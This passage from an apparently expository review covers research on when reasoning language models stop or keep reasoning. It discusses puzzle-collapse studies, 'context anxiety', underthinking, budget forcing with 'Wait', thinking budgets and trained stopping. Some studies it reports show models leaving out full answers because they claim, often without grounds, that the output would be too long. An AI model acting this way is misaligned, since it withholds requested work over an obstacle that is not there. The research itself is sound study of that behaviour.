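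Total token use also dropped at that point, but a mistake ends the run, so a run that fails on the first request uses few tokens regardless of the model's effort. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues therefore prefer the average number of tokens per request. That average also rose with puzzle size and then fell once the puzzles were too hard, even though no single answer was long.

They then had two copies of the model take turns proposing moves. The pair did worse, with trouble starting at 4 disks, but didn't give up on the larger puzzles, where their token use stayed high. In most trials, they made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

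The River Crossing results changed far more. When the test included only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which takes up to 200 moves. It also had little difficulty with two-person boats, which were used in the three-pair puzzle that earlier models mostly failed. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat, which have few valid solutions. The model used the most tokens on these cases, so its traces didn't get shorter on the hardest versions of this puzzle.

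The collapse on Tower of Hanoi and the drop in reasoning tokens both hold up despite these objections. But the evidence doesn't show that models were abandoning puzzles they would otherwise have solved. The drop in reasoning tokens may not mean that models did less work. Lawsen notes that on large puzzles models often go straight to the final list of moves. Skipping the draft would shorten the reasoning trace, which Shojaee and colleagues measured, but not the answer.

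### Traces that mention running out of room

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross et al., 2026) looks for direct evidence that models stop because they misjudge how much room they have left to write. The paper calls this context anxiety, a term the software company Cognition coined after Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up work early near its token limit. Six models solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 2 to 12 disks, 30 at each size tested, which gave 1,585 usable responses. The prompt didn't mention a token limit, so the models had to rely on their own estimate of how much they could write.

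To detect the problem, another language model read each trace and counted statements that the full answer would be too long or impractical to write out. Remarks that the puzzle was difficult didn't count. Six models used as judges agreed with each other 77.9 percent of the time on average. Three people also labeled 50 of the traces. Compared with their consensus, the model judges missed 20 percent of the traces with such statements and wrongly flagged 21 percent of the others. The three people agreed with each other only moderately, so the category is somewhat vague.

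The table shows accuracy on the larger puzzles and the share of each model's failures that contained a statement about length.

| Model | 8 disks | 10 disks | 12 disks | Failures that mention length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 41% | 8% | 0% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29% | 5% | 0% | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 34% | 7% | 0% | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 61% | 22% | 4% | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 16% | 2% | 10.7% |
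| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% | 3% | 0% | 5.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest accuracy and mentioned length least often, so models can fail at these sizes without mentioning length. But after adjusting for the model and the number of disks, Igbinedion and colleagues found that responses that mentioned length were 15.3 percentage points less accurate. When they were correct, they were about 2,300 tokens longer, which the paper reports as a 54 percent increase.

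The researchers repeated the test with shortest-path puzzles, in which the model guides a piece across a grid with blocked cells. Accuracy was again much lower when the trace mentioned length. But the correct answers were shorter this time, although the paper describes the results as similar to those on Tower of Hanoi. Any concern about running out of room was clearly unfounded, because the prompt asked for only one short line per move and the longest solution has about 24 moves. The paper estimates that the largest grid needs about 7,000 tokens, but this assumes that the model prints the whole grid after each move.

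On Tower of Hanoi, the concern that the answer wouldn't fit was sometimes justified. The answer format was wordier than in the Apple study, and the paper estimates that Claude models used about 25 tokens per move. At that rate, a 12-disk list takes 102,375 tokens, which exceeds Claude's limit of 64,000, even though the paper states that every puzzle fits. The paper also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 2 percent of the 12-disk puzzles, so one of the figures must be wrong. For the other models, at 13 tokens per move, the list takes about 53,000 tokens, which leaves DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking less than 7,000 for reasoning. Puzzles with 12 disks account for about a third of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures, and in some of those the model may have been right that the answer wouldn't fit.

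### Whether the concern causes the failure

The accuracy gap is partly a result of how accuracy is measured. When a model calls the list too long and leaves it out, its answer is marked wrong even if it could have written the list correctly. Showing that concern about length caused the failure would require knowing how often these models would have finished the list correctly if they had tried.

The adjustment for difficulty is also incomplete. It assumes that extra disks lower accuracy by the same amount in every model. If 8 disks are unusually hard for one model, that model could fail more often and also mention length more often, and the failures would appear in the regression as an effect of the concern about length.

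Igbinedion and colleagues argue that the concern about length comes from overestimating how many tokens a solution takes. Models whose traces mentioned length overestimated by 24 percent, while the others underestimated by 19 percent. But each model was asked about the solution it had just written, so the results can't show that a wrong estimate came first and led the model to stop. An abandoned list is also short, and a model may be more likely to overestimate the length of a short text than a long one. Wrong answers that mentioned length also used more tokens than other wrong answers, so in many of them the model did not give up quickly.

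The proposed remedy offers better evidence because it changes the model's behavior. The researchers collected correct solutions from several models, discarded those that mentioned length, and trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on the reasoning in the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same number of correct solutions without removing those that mentioned length. They trained on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested on puzzles with odd numbers. The model had not trained on any shortest-path puzzles.

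| Test puzzles | Before training | Trained without length statements | Trained on all correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 disks | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 5 disks | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| 7 disks | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| 5×5 grid | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| 7×7 grid | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

If each row covers 30 puzzles, as in the main experiments, the gain is two puzzles at 5 disks and one at 7 disks. The gain on the 5×5 grid is much larger, but most of it also appears in the copy trained on all correct solutions. The filter's effect is clearest at 5 disks, where the copy trained without it did far worse. This suggests that imitating traces with length statements can harm a model, though discarding those traces may also have changed which models and puzzle sizes the training examples came from.

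The 7-disk puzzles give the best evidence of why the model fails. After training, the rate of statements about length fell from 63 to 34 percent, a drop of about nine of the 30 puzzles, yet the model solved only one more. If concern about length had been the main obstacle, accuracy should have risen further. The trained model also wrote up to 38,000 tokens on puzzles it still got wrong, so training replaced some short failed attempts with long ones. Concern about length probably does make models abandon some puzzles they could solve, but at the sizes where it is most common, it mostly occurs on puzzles that models still fail without it.

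### Abandoning a promising approach

A model can also give up on an idea without ending its trace. In January 2025, Wang, Liu and colleagues named this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They used a language model to split traces wherever the approach changed, often at a word such as "alternatively". In QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, wrong answers were on average 225 percent longer than right ones and had 418 percent more changes of approach.

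In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview recognized within 411 tokens that two equations described ellipses, which was a workable start. It then abandoned the idea, went through 24 other approaches and ended with a guess after 7,681 tokens. Wang and colleagues measure this with an underthinking score, which they average over all wrong answers:

underthinking score = 1 − (tokens up to the end of the first promising approach) / (all tokens)

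The example scores 1 − 411/7,681, or about 95 percent. A trace with no promising approach scores zero. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 37.0 percent on this measure for the 2024 AIME and 65.4 percent for the hardest MATH-500 problems.

To decide whether an approach was promising, the researchers gave it to two other models along with the right answer and asked whether the approach could lead to that answer. By this test, over 70 percent of wrong answers contained at least one promising approach. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems because, in a check on 90 traces, the test wrongly classified as promising about 18 percent of approaches that had led to wrong answers. If a trace contains six bad approaches and the errors are independent, there is a 70 percent chance that at least one will be misclassified. With ten, the chance is 87 percent. The two models were also given the answer, which the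 original model didn't have, so it might not have been able to complete the approaches that they could.

As a more direct test, and a proposed fix, Wang and colleagues lowered the probability of words that introduce a new approach, so that the model stayed with each one for longer. They report higher accuracy on difficult test sets without further training, which suggests that at least some of the abandoned approaches were worth continuing. *SmartSwitch* (2025) also found that premature switching was more frequent on harder MATH-500 problems and in wrong answers, but notes that leaving a failed approach is often correct.

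Underthinking makes a total token count hard to interpret, because a long trace may contain 25 ideas that the model gave up on too early. A larger budget would let such a model try more ideas, but wouldn't necessarily make it finish any of them.

### Newer models

Recent models still write less on the hardest problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorted difficult mathematics problems into four levels, from calibration problems at level 0 to the hardest at level 3. The table shows the average number of output tokens over all attempts, in thousands.

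| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.3 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.8 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 54.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 34.9 | 51.2 | 40.9 | 26.9 |

GPT-5.4 Pro shows the same rise and fall as the models in the Apple study. In failed attempts, token use fell from level 1 upward by 10 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 14 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Nearly every attempt at these levels failed, so counting only failures leaves out little. The drop from level 0 to level 3 is larger, from 101.7 to 73.9 thousand tokens for Claude and from 79.1 to 54.8 thousand for DeepSeek, but it is less reliable because the failed attempts at level 0 leave out the problems that the model solved quickly.

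The models also changed strategy more often per thousand tokens on the harder problems, which the paper interprets as giving up on individual approaches sooner. This may be a mistake, but correct solutions were rare above level 0, and a model that is likely to fail anyway is right to use fewer tokens.

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested more directly whether extra reasoning would help. Their main puzzle is to rearrange a row of up to 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbors, and they measured difficulty by the fewest swaps needed. Across twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and o3, accuracy fell below 50 percent at thresholds between 19 and 31 swaps. Solutions of this length are short, so output limits don't explain the drop. Reducing the context window of Llama-3.3-70B from 128,000 to 8,000 tokens left its threshold at about 28 swaps.

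Claude Opus 4.5 solved 34.8 percent of the puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps. A prompt that encouraged longer reasoning raised this to 35.6 percent, and every model gained between 0.6 and 1.2 points. The small gains suggest these models weren't failing for lack of effort, although a model that ignored the request would produce the same result. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 the minimum number of swaps raised its accuracy to 41.3 percent. Guo and colleagues ran the reasoning models at medium effort, so the models' thresholds might be higher at a stronger setting.

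Guo and colleagues classified 21 percent of the failed traces as ending prematurely. More often, the model lost track of the order of the items or applied a swap wrongly. If the same share of Claude Opus 4.5's failures ended prematurely, that would be about 14 percent of all its attempts. If those attempts had succeeded as often as the rest, its accuracy would have risen by 5 or 6 percentage points, which would make giving up a minor cause of failure on this task.

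Giving models a program that searches for the solution had a much larger effect. It raised Claude Opus 4.5 to 93.6 percent, and the twelve models to between 76 and 94 percent. The program solves these puzzles exactly, so this is close to the most a tool could contribute. Still, a model that can call tools can use one instead of continuing by hand or giving up, as long as it recognizes when to do so.

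## Forcing a model to stop or to continue

The software that runs a model controls which tokens enter the text, so it can force the model to stop or continue. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this to control the length of a reasoning trace, a method they call budget forcing. If the trace reaches a maximum length, the software inserts the end-of-thinking token, and the model has to answer from what it has written so far. If the model tries to stop too soon, the software blocks that token and appends the word "Wait", and the model continues reasoning.

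In the paper's example, the model has to count the letter r in "raspberry". It goes through the word, concludes that there are two and tries to end its reasoning. The software appends "Wait" instead. The model rereads the question, finds its mistake and correctly answers three. If a cap had ended the reasoning just after the first count, the model would have had to answer two. The software doesn't check the count in either case, so it would have added the same "Wait" if the model had counted three the first time.

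### The original results

Muennighoff and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces written by one of Google's Gemini models. The resulting model, s1-32B, scored 50.0 percent on AIME 2024 when it stopped by itself and 56.7 percent when forced to continue. The gain leveled off at six forced continuations, and forcing the model to continue too many times could send it into a loop.

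AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the gain is from 15 correct answers to 17. With two forced continuations, the model solved 16 problems when the added word was "Wait", only one more than with "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no added word. "Wait" became the usual choice anyway, and researchers have since used a similar message to keep search agents working.

The paper also compares budget forcing with instructions about length in the prompt. Its measure of control is the share of test runs that stayed within preset limits:

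control = (runs whose token use lay between the minimum and the maximum) / (all runs)

| Method | Control | Best score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 56.7% |
| Instruction to use a number of tokens | 40% | 40.0% |
| Instruction to use a number of steps | 60% | 36.7% |
| General request for short or long reasoning | 50% | 36.7% |

The model couldn't reliably count its tokens, even after training on examples with stated limits. When the instruction gave a number of steps, the model wrote many short steps or a few long ones, and the total length hardly changed.

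The comparison is somewhat unfair to the instructions, because Muennighoff and colleagues usually set only a maximum. Output under a hard cap can't exceed the maximum, so any hard cap would score 100 percent. The measure is also of little use for evaluating how well a method forces a model to continue. After a "Wait", the model might write 50 more tokens or 5,000.

Newer models still follow length instructions loosely. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to keep its reasoning under a target length on GSM8K. The model used 433 tokens when the target was 256 and 735 when the target was 1,024. Accuracy was the same at every target. The paper concludes that the request didn't control length, but the model stayed under the higher target and wrote 70 percent more than it did with the lower one. The request therefore had some effect, though it didn't keep the reasoning under the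 lower target.

### Where the rising curve comes from

OpenAI presented o1 with charts in which accuracy rises as the model reasons for longer. Muennighoff and colleagues later produced a similar curve for s1-32B by forcing it to reason for different lengths. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, argues that most of this curve comes from cutting the model's reasoning short.

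Wu capped the output length of four models on AIME 2024 at several levels. The models rarely reached the highest cap, so they performed there as they would have without one. Accuracy rose with the cap in all four models. Some problems need longer solutions than others, and each lower cap cuts off a few more of those solutions. One of the four was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model that was given reasoning training to make s1-32B, so the rise doesn't depend on that training.

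Chat models began to lose correct answers once their output was capped about 100 tokens below the length they needed. But s1-32B could still give correct answers with a third of its original output, presumably because much of the rest was redundant.

Wu contrasts this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose traces grew longer during reinforcement learning while its accuracy improved. Those longer traces came from a better model, whereas the s1 curve describes a single model under different restrictions. Raising the cap along that curve recovers accuracy that the cap had taken away, and the amount can be large. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a test of cooperation between agents, Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 30.6 percent of games with a cap of 4,096 reasoning tokens and in 59.7 percent without one.

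### What a model does after "Wait"

Only forced continuation can raise a model above its ordinary score. Wu examined its effect in the published outputs of s1-32B, which cover up to seven "Wait"s. The score rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth. Most answers never changed, but the model solved one problem with one "Wait" and failed it with two, and did the reverse on another.

Wu then added two "Wait"s to the responses of four other models, mostly over three runs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 77.8 percent before and after, and kept its previous answer about 98 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 often wrote that it would check its work and then repeated itself. In 87 percent of cases, its response to the second "Wait" was identical to its response to the first. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gained the most, from 15.6 to 18.9 percent, which is three more correct answers in 90 attempts.

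These four models received "Wait" after a complete response, along with the conversation so far. The original method inserts it in the reasoning trace, before the model writes its answer. A model may be less likely to revise a finished solution, so this part of Wu's evidence could understate the effect.

Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, placed "Wait" inside the trace and ran far more trials, including 64 attempts at each AIME problem. They used three models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces. The table shows accuracy in percent without forcing and with up to three "Wait"s.

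| Benchmark | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Qwen, 7 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.9 → 23.9 | 46.1 → 47.2 | 35.7 → 38.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3 → 23.5 | 36.4 → 36.8 | 29.3 → 30.3 |
| GSM8K | 78.1 → 80.1 | 88.8 → 91.7 | 78.4 → 84.9 |
| MATH-500 | 79.9 → 81.2 | 89.4 → 92.2 | 79.6 → 86.0 |

The standard errors are between 0.2 and 0.8 points, so the gains on the two easier benchmarks are real. On AIME, only the Llama model's gain on the 2024 problems clearly exceeds the noise. "Hmm" did about as well as "Wait" in many cases, and "Alternatively" usually did worse. A full sentence asking the model to critique its previous step rarely helped.

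The flat AIME results don't settle whether forcing works on hard problems. Ringel and colleagues capped reasoning at 9,216 tokens in these runs. In similar runs with an 8,192-token limit, the smallest model's AIME responses averaged around 8,000 tokens. Most of those traces must have been close to the limit already, with little or no room to continue after a "Wait".

They also found that the marking method can reverse the result. The usual marking script accepts an answer only in a particular format. Under that script, adding three "Wait"s lowered the smallest model's score on GSM8K from 66.0 to 62.9 percent, because the model used the required format less often. When a second language model read the answers that the script couldn't parse, adding three "Wait"s raised the score from 78.1 to 80.1 percent.

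Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul tried budget forcing on other model families, on models without reasoning training and with other keywords (*Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, ICLR 2026 blog track). They too report that it helps only in some cases.

### Why more forcing can lower accuracy

A forced continuation can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Suppose that each "Wait" corrects a share c of the wrong answers and spoils a share s of the right ones. If the model's accuracy is a, then

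change in accuracy = c × (1 − a) − s × a

In a made-up example where c is 10 percent and s is 5 percent, a model with 50 percent accuracy gains 2.5 points from the first "Wait", while a model with 80 percent accuracy loses 2 points. If the rates stay constant, repeated forcing moves both models' accuracy toward c / (c + s), which is 67 percent here. Scores would then level off, as they did for s1-32B, even though individual answers could keep switching between right and wrong.

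The correction rate depends on whether the model has what it needs to find its error. For example, it can count the letters in a word again, but it can't recall a fact it never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning didn't consistently improve most models' accuracy on short factual questions, and that some models made up more answers.

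In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) forced three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces to keep reasoning for much longer. Accuracy rose and then fell. The smallest model scored 82.2 percent on GSM8K with its usual 385 reasoning tokens, 87.3 percent with 1,100 and 70.3 percent with about 16,000. On MATH-500, its accuracy rose 1.5 points from 83.2 percent as its traces grew from 2,657 to 4,983 tokens, then fell to 78.3 percent at 16,109 tokens. Accuracy also fell as length increased in a variant that forced every trace to an exact length. If the models corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at constant rates, accuracy couldn't rise and then fall, so the rate of spoiling must increase relative to the rate of correction as the trace grows.

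Ghosal and colleagues explain the pattern by the spread of the model's answers. In their simplified model, answers are points on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve, and so does the reward, which peaks at the right answer. Let d be the distance between the two peaks and V the sum of the two curves' variances. Then

expected reward = exp(−d² / 2V) / √(2πV)

The expected reward is largest when V equals d². For example, if the distance d is 3 and the reward curve has a variance of 1, the expected reward is 0.030 when the model's answers also have a variance of 1. It reaches its maximum of 0.081 when the answers have a variance of 8, which makes V equal to 9, because they now spread far enough to cover the right one. At a variance of 99 it falls to 0.038, since most answers land too far away. The researchers conclude that the early gains from "Wait" are an illusion, since the model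 hits the right answer more often only because its answers vary more.

This explanation fits the decline better than the rise. Answers to word problems aren't points on a line where scattering a little wider will reach the right one. A model that varied its answers at random would seldom hit the right number, so a gain of 5 points on GSM8K more likely means that it corrected some real errors. (A few of the gains may also come from formatting.)

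On GSM8K, the researchers measured a rise in the entropy of the smallest model's answers, a measure of how much they vary, from 0.23 to 2.79 as its traces grew to 6,136 tokens. But more than 70 percent of its answers were apparently still right at that length. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, the wrong answers would have to be spread over more than a thousand values per question to bring it to 2.79, so it probably includes differences in wording as well as in the answers themselves.

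Ghosal and colleagues recommend spending the same tokens on many independent traces and taking a majority vote. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, this raised the smallest model's GSM8K score by 10.1 points, whereas adding "Wait"s lowered it by 11.8. That budget covers about 40 traces of normal length, each ending at a natural stop. *The Sequential Edge*, however, tested five open models on three benchmarks and found that successive attempts, each building on the last, beat parallel ones in 95.6 percent of configurations at equal token budgets. The two findings are compatible if revising an earlier attempt helps a model more than a bare "Wait" does. It is unclear how far the decline from added "Wait"s extends to stronger models, as Ghosal and colleagues tested none above 8 billion parameters.

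### Qwen3's thinking budget

Alibaba built the stopping half of the method into its Qwen3 models. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a thinking budget, which the user sets as a number of tokens. When the trace reaches that number, the software inserts a sentence, written as if by the model, that mentions the user's limited time and ends "I have to give the solution based on the thinking directly now". The software then closes the trace, and the model writes its answer.

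The Qwen team trained the models to respond both with full reasoning and with none, and the ability to answer from unfinished reasoning appeared as a side effect. The inserted sentence presumably helps by explaining the break, since a trace that ends in the middle of a calculation would be unlike anything in the training data.

The report states that performance on various tasks improves consistently as the thinking budget grows, and *Mid-Think* (2026) found the same for Qwen3-14B on MATH-500. Wu's objection applies to these curves too. The model isn't told its budget until the sentence appears, so it can't choose a shorter method or skip a check to save room. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and video, used thinking budgets of this kind and notes that these budgets differ only in where the software cuts a single sample.

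A cap that the model can't see is still useful against endless traces. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the small reasoning models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B failed to close their traces on a noticeable share of prompts. Without a cap, they filled the available space with reasoning and scored close to zero on benchmarks. The evaluators forced them to answer after 32,000 tokens, a number they call generous but arbitrary. The exact number hardly matters when a model is stuck in a loop, but when it is still making progress, the user needs to know in advance roughly how long the problem takes. Budget forcing lets users set the length of a trace but doesn't help them estimate how long it should be.

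### A deadline for each question

In *ThoughtTerminator*, Pu, Saxon and colleagues (2025) try to match the length of a model's answer to the difficulty of the question. They define difficulty as the share of attempts that fail, averaged over several models, and sort their training questions into ten levels. They then train a language model to predict the level of a new question. The deadline for each level is the average length of the shortest correct answers to training questions at that level.

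While the model reasons, the program interrupts it at regular intervals to state how many tokens it has used and how many remain. The interval is 250 tokens or half the deadline, whichever is smaller, so a model with a 400-token deadline gets a reminder at 200 tokens. At each interruption, the program also checks for an answer in the required format and ends the trace if it finds one. If there is no answer by the deadline, the program forces the model to give one.

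Standard benchmarks contain few questions on which a model should stop almost immediately, so Pu and colleagues wrote DUMB500, a set of 500 very easy ones. The questions cover arithmetic, small talk, basic programming and short writing tasks. Models that wrote more were no more accurate on arithmetic and scored lower in the other three categories. The graders marked chat and writing answers partly on conciseness, which may account for some of the lower scores.

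With *ThoughtTerminator*, every model tested on the easy arithmetic questions used far fewer unnecessary tokens and solved about as many questions or more. The standard is lenient, because a question counts as solved if any of ten attempts is right. A model with only a 20 percent chance of being right on each attempt would solve about 89 percent of questions if its attempts were independent.

To test whether the reminders matter, the researchers also cut off DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B at the deadline without warning. With reminders, the model did 18 percent better on the easy arithmetic questions and 6 percent better on MATH-500. It did about equally well with and without them on GPQA and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. This is some evidence that telling a model its remaining budget, unlike just imposing a cap, can help it finish in time, at least when the question is easy enough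 to finish early.

The table shows the overall results. Excess tokens are the average number of tokens beyond the length of the shortest correct answer that any of the models gave to the same question.

| Model | Excess tokens: normal → with *ThoughtTerminator* | Accuracy: normal → with *ThoughtTerminator* |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 3,698 → 693 | 80% → 79% |
| QwQ-32B | 11,248 → 1,021 | 94% → 80% |
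| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4,262 → 882 | 50% → 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 4,001 → 948 | 73% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5,755 → 1,148 | 92% → 80% |

Pu and colleagues write that overthinking drops dramatically and accuracy increases, but average accuracy rises, from 78 to 80 percent, only because of the smallest model. The other four fall from 85 to 80 percent on average, and the two most accurate of them lose 14 and 12 points. The five models start 44 points apart and end within 2 points of each other, so the deadlines seem to determine the score more than the model does. The deadlines were too short for the strongest models, possibly because a deadline based on the shortest correct answers leaves no room for an attempt of ordinary length.

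Setting the length per question works better than a single cap. The researchers compared the predicted deadlines with fixed deadlines of between 200 and 2,000 tokens on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The predicted deadlines solved the most questions on MATH-500 and DUMB500 and nearly the most on the other two sets, with far fewer tokens. Longer deadlines helped up to a point on all four sets, so a generous fixed deadline would mainly waste tokens on the easy questions, which a predicted deadline can avoid.

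The prediction is still made before the model writes anything, so it can't adjust to differences between traces on the same question. Pu and colleagues found that QwQ-32B's longest and shortest answers to the same question differed by 13,662 tokens on average. They also measure difficulty by how often models fail, so questions that need long reasoning and questions the model can't solve at any length fall into the same level and get the same deadline.

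## Trained stopping compared with a lower token cap

A token cap shortens a trace without changing how the model reasons. Developers can instead train the model to write less. Because a cap requires no training, this is worthwhile only if the trained model gives better answers than the original model does when capped to the same average length.

The comparison depends on average response length, which differs from the cap. Under a cap of 4,096 tokens, the average may be about 3,000 because many responses end earlier on their own. A model trained to stop can have the same average and still write 10,000 tokens on a hard question.

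### What a cap costs

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured what happens to Qwen3 models when the reasoning and the answer share one cap. If r is the share of responses that the cap truncates, then

accuracy = (1 − r) × accuracy of finished responses + r × accuracy of truncated responses

On GSM8K with a cap of 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B finished 37.4 percent of its responses, and 99.0 percent of those were right. Of the 62.6 percent it didn't finish, 31.8 percent were still marked right, because the software searched the unfinished text for an answer and otherwise took the last number. Overall accuracy was therefore 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8, or 56.9 percent. With reasoning switched off, the model scored 93.1 percent under the same cap and used 152 tokens on average.

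The formula only splits an average into two parts, so it always fits the data it comes from, but it does show where the losses arise. Here, almost all of them come from truncation. The model would still score below 99.0 percent if every response could finish, because the questions it finishes within 512 tokens are also the easier ones. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, reasoning caught up with the direct answers, at about 93 percent. The researchers always took the model's most likely next token, so the responses that had finished under the lower cap should be unchanged, and the rest must be right about 90 percent of the time for the total to reach 93 percent.

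The same cap does more damage to a model that writes longer traces. Qwen3.5-27B finished only 0.7 percent of its GSM8K responses within 512 tokens and scored 18.4 percent, against 95.5 percent without reasoning. Setting the two modes equal shows how many traces have to finish before reasoning is worth using:

share that must finish = (accuracy without reasoning − accuracy of truncated responses) / (accuracy of finished responses − accuracy of truncated responses)

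Nie and colleagues put this share at about 97 percent for the 27-billion-parameter model. On an easy benchmark, a cap that truncates even one trace in ten makes reasoning worse than answering directly.

Some of the accuracy lost to truncation can be recovered. When the researchers gave truncated traces back to the model, with reasoning switched off and a separate allowance for the answer, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 12.2 points at a reasoning limit that truncated 91 percent of traces. At a higher limit, which truncated 55 percent, the gain was 2.2 points. A fair comparison of trained stopping with a token cap therefore has to let the truncated model answer.

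### Training a model to recognize a settled answer

Brown, Fu and Russell (2026), in *Settle*, made this comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B to close its reasoning trace once its answer had stopped changing.

The researchers built their training data from 1,000 traces that the model had written, 20 for each of 50 mathematics problems. At up to 40 points in each trace, they ended the reasoning in a copy of the trace and had the model state a short answer. They labeled a point "stop" if its answer and every later answer agreed with the one at the end of the trace, and "continue" otherwise.

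In one trace about a pie chart, the model first reached the right answer, 107 degrees, after 1,235 tokens. It later changed to 106, then returned to 107 and kept that answer from token 1,573 onward. A rule based on the first right answer would label token 1,235 as a stopping point, but the stability rule doesn't allow stopping until token 1,573.

The labels don't depend on an answer key, so points where the model has settled on a wrong answer also get a stop label, because the rest of the trace didn't correct the mistake. There were 689 such points out of 40,000. The labels are weaker for the 46 percent of traces that hit a cap of 8,192 tokens, where "stable" only means that the answer didn't change before the cutoff.

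Training then adjusts p, the probability of the end-of-thinking token at each labeled point:

- at a stop label, the loss is −w × log p
- at a continue label, the loss is −log(1 − p)

The weight w is 0.10 in the main version, so the loss counts stopping too early ten times as heavily as continuing too long. Suppose that, of all the points that look alike to the model, a share q are stable. The total loss is then lowest when

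p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With w at 0.10, the model should stop with a probability of 47 percent where 90 percent of similar points are stable, and 91 percent where 99 percent are. Raising w to 0.25 increases the 47 percent to 69 percent. The weight therefore acts roughly like the token cost in the stopping rule, because the model stops on less evidence when the weight is higher.

A second part of the loss keeps the trained model's other predictions close to the original model's. Without it, the trained model repeated the end-of-thinking token or never gave a final answer, and its accuracy fell to 0.03 percent.

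The table compares the original model under six caps with two trained versions on MATH-500. Whenever a response reached its cap, the software prompted the model for a final answer.

| Model | Cap | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,048 | 78.0% | 1,950 |
| Original | 3,072 | 83.8% | 2,624 |
| Original | 4,096 | 87.7% | 3,115 |
| Original | 6,144 | 91.6% | 3,781 |
| Original | 8,192 | 93.5% | 4,198 |
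| Original | 16,384 | 95.7% | 4,869 |
| Trained, w = 0.25 | 16,384 | 93.7% | 2,356 |
| Trained, w = 0.10 | 16,384 | 94.7% | 2,904 |

The version with the lower weight is 7 points more accurate than the original model under a 4,096-token cap (94.73 against 87.70 percent) and uses slightly fewer tokens. The original would need a cap above 8,192 tokens to match that accuracy. Over three runs under the highest cap, the original averaged 95.2 percent, so training lowered accuracy by about half a point, which is within the noise, and cut token use by 40 percent.

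The time saved depends on how many requests the processor handles at once. The median wait fell from 13.3 to 7.7 seconds when a single processor handled one request at a time, but the total time fell by only 7 percent when it handled 32 together.

### How much of the gain comes from better timing

A control experiment by Brown and colleagues suggests that the trained model beats a lower token cap only partly because it has learned when to stop. They trained a copy on shuffled labels, which no longer matched the points where the answer had settled. The copy scored 86.8 percent with 1,296 tokens on average, while the original model scored 83.8 percent under a cap that let it use twice as many. The copy therefore beat the cap without useful information about when to stop, though it isn't directly comparable with the main versions because it had a higher stopping weight and different training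 traces.

The difference probably comes from what happens after reasoning stops. A trained model closes its trace and writes an ordinary answer, in which it can still work through the remaining steps. When the original model hits the cap, the software starts a final answer for it and the model has to fill in the result immediately. A cap on the reasoning alone, like Qwen3's thinking budget, would probably have been a stronger baseline.

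Another test suggests that the model learned something about timing. The researchers paired unfinished traces of the same length, one with a right answer that would stay right and one without, and checked which had the higher probability of stopping. In the trained model, the trace with the lasting right answer did in 81 percent of pairs, compared with 51 percent in the original model, which is about chance. When both traces already had the right answer and only one would keep it, the trained model ranked them correctly 70 percent of the time. However, the two traces in each pair came from different questions, so a model that had only learned to recognize easy questions would also do fairly well on this test.

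How the training uses the stopping points matters too. The researchers also cut the same traces at the first stable answer and trained the model to imitate the shortened text. With w at 0.25, their own method scored 93.6 percent and imitation scored 87.5, though both used about 2,350 tokens. The explicit "continue" labels and the penalty for drifting from the original model probably matter more to this gap than the number of acceptable stopping points. An imitated trace has only one stopping point, while their method marks every stable point as acceptable, but putting all the weight on the first stable point lowered their method's accuracy by only 0.8 points, which is within the noise.

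An early-exit rule can also beat a cap without training. DEER, which is applied from outside the model and checks its confidence in trial answers, scored 94.0 percent with 2,795 tokens, including those used for the checks.

### Wrong answers and unfinished ones

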